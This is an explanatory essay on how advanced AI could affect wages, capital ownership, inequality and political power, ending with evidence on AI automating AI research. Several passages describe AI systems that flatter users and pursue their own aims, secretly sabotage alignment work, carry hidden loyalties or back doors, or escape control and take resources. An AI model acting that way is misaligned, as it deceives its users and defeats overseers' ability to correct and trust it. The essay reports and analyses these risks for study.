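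If any essential work still needs people, cheap machines make that work more valuable. Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could then rise. By Korinek and Suh's formulas, if only a tenth of all tasks stayed with people permanently, wages could rise almost tenfold before levelling off, and workers would receive about half of national income. This result depends on their assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so customers can't easily replace the work people do with more of what machines make.

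The human tenth could consist of jobs that people don't want machines to do, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh suggest. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson argues more broadly that people want other people, and expects AI art to make human art more valuable. Restrepo doubts that this can push wages up indefinitely. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that is always available and has the skills of the world's best therapists. On this view, extra computing power can make up for the lack of a human, so the ceiling on wages still applies.

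That is plausible for therapy but less so for a judge, whose authority may depend on being human. Wages can keep rising if customers continue to spend a large part of their income on human services, even when machine services become nearly free and human ones remain expensive. If most customers switch to machines, the remaining jobs may be pleasant but won't pay more as the economy grows.

Thompson also points out that farming employed 81% of the US population in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, and that people moved into work nobody had imagined. Korinek and Suh respond that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting, reading, and judging the result. Former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, but AGI would be able to do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

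Slow adoption would also help. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects change to take years and probably decades, with rapid upheavals in particular jobs but no persistent mass unemployment. Korinek and Suh find that deliberately slowing automation could benefit workers substantially, though the losses in output would grow. In their model, a slower pace gives investment time to catch up. But if AI eventually does everything, delay only postpones the fall in wages.

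Berger also thinks people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output is for. One answer comes from Korinek and Suh's model, in which 56% of a fully automated economy's output goes into building more machines.

### Who owns the machines

If most income comes from capital, living standards depend on who owns it. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

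Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would gain little value from automation. They suggest that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

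Poorer countries would suffer too. They have been catching up by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive, but this would no longer help much if production didn't need workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. The labour share vanishes only if machines keep earning more than the return investors require, no matter how many machines are built. Rapid progress makes old machines obsolete sooner, which raises that required return. This objection has some force, but on Korinek and Suh's numbers machines would have to lose 46% of their value every year, instead of 10%, before investors stopped adding to the stock of machines.

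Albrecht also argues that labour would become worthless only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose their advantage sooner, because once machines can do enough tasks, an extra worker and an extra machine are interchangeable, even though some tasks still need people.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. While production still needs workers, taxing capital discourages investment, which lowers wages. The race between automation and investment supports this objection, because a badly timed capital tax could let automation outpace investment. The objection doesn't rule out taxing capital once labour is no longer scarce, because workers would then have little left to lose from lower investment.

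Other critics question the assumed scenario. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone can have everything they want, though people without capital would get those things only if someone gave them a share. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans still hold most of the capital, can control their own investment decisions, and live under laws that protect property however much a person owns. If AI systems escaped human control, a tax on their owners would not help.

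### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on how AI would affect the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5% and a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. Since the survey closed, AI has become far better at completing whole freelance projects, so some respondents might now answer differently.

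*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put their answers into a model of the economy. About half expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. The model's median result was a 4% fall in office and professional employment and an unemployment rate of 4.6%, compared with 3.8% without AI.

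In 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he sees models before the public does, but this is his personal judgement, and his company has an interest in people believing its products are powerful. His warning covers the period to 2030, so today's low unemployment doesn't refute it.

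Forecasts of when AI will match people vary even more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are also personal judgements, and they concern different events, because AI could match every expert years before there were enough chips and robots to replace every worker.

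### What today's data can show

Korinek and colleagues also model three scenarios for the years to 2030, starting from the same measurements. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI can do 14% of tasks and assume that people use it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The share of tasks AI can do and the share of that work people use it for then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first and then faster. The table shows the product of the two shares, calculated with their formula for the curves.

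| Share of work affected by AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the end of 2026, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point of work. The labour-market data are much too imprecise to detect the effects of such a small difference, since the best-known American comparison can't rule out a 4.5% relative fall in exposed employment. But by 2030, unemployment is 3.9% in the modest scenario and 11.9% in the extreme one, where office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence against a large one in four years. Rising wages wouldn't rule out a large effect either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages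 rise until shortly before they collapse.

Even the extreme scenario is far from AGI, as it leaves out advances in robotics. Average wages in that scenario are 10% higher than without AI because workers in physical jobs become scarce. This result depends heavily on investment. With the same AI, average wages would be 9% lower than without AI if capital were slow to expand, and 30% higher if it could expand freely.

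Some measurements would distinguish the scenarios sooner than unemployment:

| Measurement | Modest | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of work affected by AI, mid-2026 to mid-2027 | 37% | 220% |
| Share of AI use that automates tasks | 50% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pay outside office and professional work in 2030, relative to no AI | +1% | +34% |
| Net return on capital in 2030 (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 8.3% |

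The available figures do not all support the same scenario. The share of US work hours in which people use AI grew by about 30% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, which resembles the modest scenario. About half of chat use of Claude looks like automation, compared with about three quarters of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software.

AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use. In about a year, the share of Remote Labor Index projects that the best AI can't complete fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a relative drop of about 40%. If the share of all tasks left for people shrank at that rate, automation would outpace even the 18% yearly growth in capital that Korinek and Suh assume in their model. But the index covers freelance projects done on a computer, and even where AI can do a project, there may not be enough machines to do all such work. To apply the model to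 the whole economy, researchers would need a fixed set of tests, repeated every year, that also covers work such as nursing, plumbing and managing people.

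## Would people lose political power if their labour lost its value?

People whose work is worth nothing could still vote, own shares and collect a pension. Two works from 2025 argue that these protections would weaken, because governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they need them. If AI did all the work, that need would fade, and people might permanently lose control of their future. This is the most direct argument that AI's effects on labour could end in an existential catastrophe. History gives fair support to the idea that rulers share power with people they depend on. There is much less support for the claims that everyone, including the rich, would lose power and that nobody could win it back.

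### Two versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on what governments and companies gain from looking after people. Both arguments need four premises:

1. States and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and obedience.
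2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Institutions will then drift away from people's interests, even if people still have votes and property.
4. The loss will be permanent.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only 24%.

A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to educate its citizens, because it collects more when they earn more. If its money comes from AI companies instead, a school costs as much as before but brings in nothing. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but worry that nobody with money would have a reason to pay for the school. Similarly, companies offer programmers high salaries and free meals to keep them from leaving, and make things for ordinary people because they can pay. If most people had no income, a café chain would lose its customers,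 while landlords and energy companies could prosper by serving other companies.

The two works disagree about who loses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes companies, officials and voters to rely on AI, and each loss of influence makes the next more likely, until even presidents and chief executives are no longer in control. This can happen without anyone seizing power or even wanting it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful people stay in charge, at least for a while, and everyone else loses. Drago and Laine describe outcomes ranging from a richer but more unequal Norway, where nobody can rise by talent, to a permanent aristocracy and, at worst, extinction.

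Only the first account clearly fits the definition of an existential catastrophe, because a world run by a few hundred people is still under human control. But the economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that tyranny by the people who control AI may not be much better than destruction by AI.

### Why elites shared power

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European elites gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained this as a way to prevent revolution. Poor people can organise a revolt only now and then, such as during a crisis. A frightened elite can promise them money, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable because they can then enforce it.

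Suppose the average citizen can expect to gain $2,000 a year from a revolt, after allowing for the chance that it fails, but citizens can revolt in only one year out of five. The elite can afford to pay each citizen $5,000 in a year when they can revolt, and pays nothing in the other four. Those payments average $1,000 a year, so citizens do better by revolting unless the elite offers something lasting. If automated policing cut the expected gain from revolt to $500 a year, occasional payments would be enough. If revolt were hopeless, the elite would not have to offer anything.

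*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model of why capitalism survives its crises. In the model, the elite redistributes just enough income to prevent a revolution, so the threat of one constantly affects policy even though none takes place. The paper cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when signs of a revolutionary threat were stronger. It also cites Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

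This evidence is stronger support for the claim that elites share power with people they fear than for the claim that they share it with people whose work they need. Unemployed people can still revolt, so losing their jobs would not by itself remove the threat they pose to elites. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that threat even if everyone still had a job.

Military history fits this distinction. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and co-authors on how weapons affected ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and both power and wealth became more evenly spread. Carvalho cites the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. These examples were chosen to fit a theory, but they suggest that people's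 usefulness in war can matter as much as their usefulness at work.

Being useful has never guaranteed political power. Enslaved people produced much of the wealth of the American South and had no vote. Workers gain influence when they can refuse to work, which usually requires organisation. Even organised labour may do little to protect democracy today. In *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) found that existing unions were not key players in resisting any of 11 recent attempts by elected governments to undermine democracy. Across the OECD, antidemocratic parties did not have lower vote shares in countries with stronger unions. If workers' bargaining power no longer protects democracy, losing what remains of it would change less than Drago and Laine fear. But Ahlquist and Ntounias attribute the unions' weakness to their long decline, so their result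 also fits the view that democracy becomes more fragile as workers lose power.

Drago and Laine acknowledge two other reasons why states came to treat people better: the ideas of the Enlightenment and growing wealth. AI would probably add to that wealth, making it easier for states to be generous. But they argue that states compete, and that a state that spends on people it doesn't need may lose to one that avoids such spending.

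### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already rely on income that requires little work from their citizens. As Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* explains, a government that controls oil or minerals does not need to raise taxes and so does not need to foster democracy. Researchers use the term "resource curse" for the harm that resource wealth can do to a country, and Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after it.

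Researchers dispute whether oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that older differences between countries can look like an effect of oil in such comparisons. For example, a kingdom that was autocratic for centuries before anyone drilled there would count as evidence that oil harms democracy. They instead followed countries over long periods and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then reanalysed the data and found that oil had held back democracy since about 1980, after many governments had taken over the oil industry from foreign companies.

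If Ross and Andersen are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the government collects the income. The equivalent for AI would be a government that gets most of its income from taxing or owning a few AI companies. The comparison with oil is weaker where many firms and households earn income from cheap AI.

Oil income also leads to very different results in different countries. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses oil states to argue that AI could make governments neglect their people, but its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and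 Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The mechanism is the same as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and obedience again matters more than work. Drago and Laine doubt that this mechanism would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI, because the autocrat could spot nearly every plot and use drones against any uprising.

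The share of government income that comes from resources is a poor guide by itself. Drago and Laine put it at about 30% in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per person, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong, Simon Lermen objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be useful. He is right that it can't show that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine also cite better evidence, a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

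Oil seems to keep autocrats in power more than it destroys established democracies, which is a serious problem for the argument as applied to rich democracies, where most of the leading AI companies are. Drago and Laine answer that AI would be a stronger curse than oil because it doesn't run out and because oil states still need people to pump the oil, run the ministries and guard the palace. In Iran, strikes by oil workers helped bring down the shah in 1979. A state with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have that weakness, but no such state has existed, so the history of oil can't show what it would do.

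### Power without work

People can have political power without working. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet they vote, own property and receive payments that politicians are reluctant to cut.

But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions, have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. A whole population of non-workers would have no such allies. It would depend on the owners of AI, who might have no reason to expect to need help themselves. The closest real examples are oil-rich monarchies such as Oman, where citizens live well but can't vote out their ruler. These examples give reason to doubt that people without economic leverage must become poor, but also that they would keep political control.

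Governments of rich countries still depend heavily on working people for revenue. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Most of the rest comes from taxes on people's earnings and spending. They suggest watching whether this mix shifts towards that of an oil state. This is a useful test because official statistics already record the mix.

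Wages would be a worse warning sign. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, workers' share of income drops from 50% to 1% while their pay stays the same. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that came from workers would fall by the same amount.

AI is still far from removing the need for people. Americans used generative AI in about 6% of their working hours in mid-2026, and robots lag behind software. A state that still needs nurses, plumbers and soldiers has reason to keep at least those people healthy and content. Carvalho thinks the need for people could fade faster than AI's progress alone suggests, because people who expect to be outcompeted by machines may stop learning difficult skills. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be extremely bad.

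### Votes, property and AI that serves its users

Even if nobody needed human work, people could use their votes and property to protect themselves. Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how a small group could seize power with AI, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he describes as very rough. He accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that the income from AI's work would go to the machines' human owners. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax away more than half of that income. People with money would also keep much of their influence over culture, because they would decide which films, news and ideas find a paying audience.

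Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the US, China and the main AI companies would lose power. If AI did what its users wanted, it would warn these leaders of the danger, and there are few enough of them to agree on limits. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans instead. He guesses that a future in which AI follows instructions but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either concentrated power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended).

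A common reply is that competition would punish leaders and owners who tried to stay in control. Suppose half of all capital belongs to people who supervise their AI closely and earn 10% a year, and half to people who let it act freely and earn 15%. After 30 years, the cautious owners' share has fallen from 50% to 21%, but they are 17 times as rich as when they started. They are in danger only if the others can use their greater wealth to buy up land, change the laws or build armies. Competition therefore does the most damage where property rights are weak, and between countries, which have no common police force.

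Davidson also tries to construct the strongest case for total disempowerment. In this scenario, around 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. The products that sell best flatter people and pursue some aims of their own. Users come to see nothing wrong with this, partly because they profit from it, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years. Davidson doubts this would last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment. Those systems would probably make progress if they were willing to help. If they secretly sabotaged the work, people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

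His case is convincing for people who own plenty of capital, but people who own little or nothing would have to rely on votes. A majority without jobs could vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, though Drago and Laine worry that a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI use now, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. Starting early would help because abolishing a payment that people already receive is harder than refusing a new one, although a government that no longer feared its citizens could still abolish the payment.

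Giving everyone a share of the capital would reduce the problem. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracies may become less stable if workers own little of the capital stock, and cites Norway's fund as a case where oil profits plausibly benefit most citizens. Like tax-funded payments, a public fund pays out only while the government honours people's claims. Shares in people's own names are harder to take away, though poor owners might sell them.

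Drago and Laine want AI that acts for its individual user, so that ordinary people can use it to earn a living and defend their interests. A personal AI could read every proposed law and warn its owner about those that matter to them. But richer people could afford more and better AI, so a landlord could get more protection from it than a tenant. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes Drago as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, so he may have a commercial interest in such remedies.

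### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and their ability to refuse helps protect everyone else's freedom. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects as the most likely plotters.

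The report identifies three ways in which advanced AI could help them:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI that other people trust and use.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each of whom has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 1%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 33%. Real commanders watch one another, so support for a plot can spread or collapse quickly, but the example shows why replacing even part of the chain of command matters.

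Automation could also make some coups harder. Drago and Laine note that a government can code limits into an AI army, whereas human soldiers follow social norms that they may abandon. They consider the overall effect uncertain. An AI that always refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear, but much depends on who can change the code. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways for plotters to take over a military's AI, including back doors, instructions secretly added by insiders, and hacking.

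Refusal can also prevent accidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether AI controlling dangerous weapons could leave room for such disobedience. It predicts that military leaders will find AI faster and possibly cheaper than people, and will consider it irresponsible not to use AI. It suggests that countries insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, since each side is safer if the other's weapons can't act alone.

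The loss of political power is the best-supported link between human work and catastrophe, because it would require changes to only a small number of jobs, not the end of all paid work. For the same reason, it has little to do with the labour market as a whole. The armed forces and senior civil service could automate while unemployment stayed at 4%, and a country could lose most of its office jobs while its army remained human. Employment figures would therefore not be enough to tell whether soldiers and senior officials had been replaced. A law requiring human consent to the use of force within the country would do more to preserve this check on power than any policy to protect jobs in general.

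### Is unemployment the main danger?

A LessWrong post started a long argument about whether technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines, is the main danger from AI. According to the post, ordinary people mostly worry about their jobs while many of the forum's users worry that AI will kill everyone, but both fears have the same source. It argues that society looks after people because they produce value, and that if humans stayed competitive at most tasks, even a selfish AI would want to trade with them or enslave them rather than let them die.

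The main reply is that conflict over resources is different from unemployment. People who can't compete with AI might still find work because of comparative advantage, and people without work can live on what they own, as retired people do. If AI respected property rights, humanity could always feed itself from its own land. The danger is that AI may have a use for that land and be strong enough to take it. On this view, calling that unemployment would be like calling a war unemployment because the two sides could have traded instead.

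That is right about AI that takes what it wants by force. People with jobs would be no safer from it than people without them, so protecting jobs would not help. But the reply takes property rights for granted, and supporters of the original post ask where those rights come from. States enforce them, and states have had to listen to their citizens partly because they recruit soldiers and police from among them. Property rights also protect humanity as a whole better than they protect most individuals, because capital is unevenly owned. One participant estimates that the poorest 88% of people own about 15% of the world's capital.

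Another participant argues that anyone able to make AI respect property could probably also make it obey a law that guarantees poor people an income. This is technically plausible, but somebody still has to pass the law. Whether they would is the problem Drago and Laine describe, and it remains even if AI follows orders perfectly.

"Unemployment" therefore describes the main danger better if AI obeys its owners than if it is likely to turn on people. Lermen thinks obedient AI is implausible because that case seems to assume that progress stops after machines can do every job but before they become dangerous. Progress would not have to stop if researchers learned to control AI as it improved. Even so, the argument from labour is most relevant in a fairly narrow range of futures, in which AI can replace nearly everyone and is safe enough to obey its owners.

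### What would make the loss permanent

People have lost power many times and won it back, for example when a dictator died, oil prices fell or soldiers changed sides. Davidson expects gradual losses to be easier to reverse than a sudden takeover, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. A loss of power that affected everyone would also give everyone a strong reason to act.

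This is reassuring about the outcome he considers unlikely, in which all humans lose, but much less so about the one he expects. If a small elite gained from the change, the people best able to reverse it would have the least reason to do so. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice.

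Several things could stop everyone else from reversing the loss. Automated police and soldiers could make revolt and refusal useless. People could forget how to run farms, power stations and courts without AI, so that switching it off would cause a disaster. Countries that restored human control could also lose out to those that didn't. None of these obstacles is certain to last, because rivals can hack an automated army, people can relearn skills from books, and countries can sign treaties. The loss would be hardest to reverse under a world government with a loyal AI army, because it would have no foreign rivals and no human soldiers who might change sides.

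The British monarchy is a partial precedent for powerful people losing control. Kings and queens kept their palaces and titles while Parliament took over their powers. A LessWrong user who criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the monarchy gave way partly out of fear of revolution, after America and France had shown what could happen to kings who resisted. By analogy, human leaders would surrender to AI only after it had overthrown some of them by force, which is closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

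Another comment on the paper is that it needs more concrete scenarios. Davidson similarly wants examples of decisions that would benefit companies or states but badly harm people, such as no longer growing food, with some estimate of how strong the incentives would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress.

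Whether people could resist losing political power depends on which work AI takes over first. If it takes over office work first, millions of people will have a reason to object while governments still need human soldiers, police and taxpayers. If governments automate surveillance and the armed forces first, people could lose the means to resist while most of them still have jobs and see no reason to protest.

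## Could job losses raise catastrophic risk in other ways?

Job losses could also raise catastrophic risk by destabilising countries or by changing how governments regulate AI. Both are plausible, but the evidence covers only the early steps towards catastrophe, such as how job losses affect voting. The automation of AI research is more worrying because it has already begun and could bring dangerous AI sooner without putting anybody out of work.

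### From lost jobs to unstable countries

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, describe three ways rapid automation could multiply existential risks. Skilled people who lose their jobs may become more willing to use AI for an attack. Voters may turn to authoritarian parties, which would make it harder for countries to agree on limits to AI. Tension within and between countries may make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that the harm AI does today could make other existential risks worse. Neither paper estimates how large these effects would be.

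The effect of economic shocks on voting is well documented. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi compared parts of the US with more and less competition from Chinese imports. The harder-hit areas became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, and their campaign donations became more polarised. In a separate note on the 2016 presidential election, the same economists calculated that the Democrats would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) concluded that the Democrats would also have won those three states if the use of industrial robots had grown less. Both findings can be right because Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point. Colantone and Stanig (2018) studied the Brexit referendum and found that the vote to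 leave the EU was about two percentage points higher in regions where the import shock was one standard deviation larger.

Shifts of this size can change who governs a country, but they fall far short of state failure. AI's effects may also differ from those of Chinese imports, which eliminated roughly two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, many of them in towns that depended on a few factories. So far, AI seems mainly to have kept some young people out of office jobs, and graduates who were never hired have no single event, such as a factory closure, to blame.

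Deeper crises have had larger political effects. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by an average of 30% after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not start in the financial system. According to de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), one bad year in the 1930s did little for extremist parties, but a depression lasting years helped them considerably. If AI caused unemployment, how long the unemployment lasted might therefore matter more than how high it rose.

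The evidence on war is weaker. In 2004 Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti estimated that a five-point drop in economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by half. Ciccone later disputed this, and Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that swings in the prices of countries' commodity exports did not start new conflicts, even in countries at high risk. These studies mostly cover poor countries that depend on farming or raw materials. No comparable evidence links unemployment to war between nuclear powers. Sterri and Skjelbred cite Caldara and Iacoviello's *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* on this point, but that paper mainly examines how geopolitical tension affects investment and employment, rather than the reverse.

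There is some evidence that unemployment can help violent groups recruit more capable attackers. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2012) found that Palestinian organisations recruited better-educated and more experienced suicide bombers when unemployment was high. But Sterri and Skjelbred themselves describe misuse as depending on both how many skilled people are willing to attack and how available the technology is. Even if every potential attacker were unemployed, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 12% would roughly triple their number. If AI enabled ten times as many people to make a biological weapon, the number of capable attackers would rise tenfold with no change in unemployment. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities would therefore probably do more to prevent such attacks than protecting jobs.

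### When AI automates AI research

AI companies employ researchers to improve their models. If AI does some of this work, the better models that result can do more of it. The potential for this feedback is greater in AI research than in any other occupation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how far this has gone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is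 that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR had other evidence that it found more informative than the benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of it on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

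If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If only software is improving faster, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving software takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only researchers' work has increased, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed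 them down.

Cotra's calculation leaves out growth in the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical company whose software improves 2.5 times as fast as before.

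| Increase in computing power for experiments, beyond the old trend | Increase in research labour needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.0 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input and could still have contributed. If Tadepalli is right, AI has sped up research less than METR thinks, and governments could slow that research by limiting computing power for experiments.

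Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research problems. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a level of performance that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2.

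The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores on this measure have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, which they call a naive substitution, and the model's median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

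There are good reasons to doubt that forecast. Models are reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the two models they tested did about half as well, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for a component that was new to the literature and found none. This is less of a limitation because the experts' submissions didn't contain one either.

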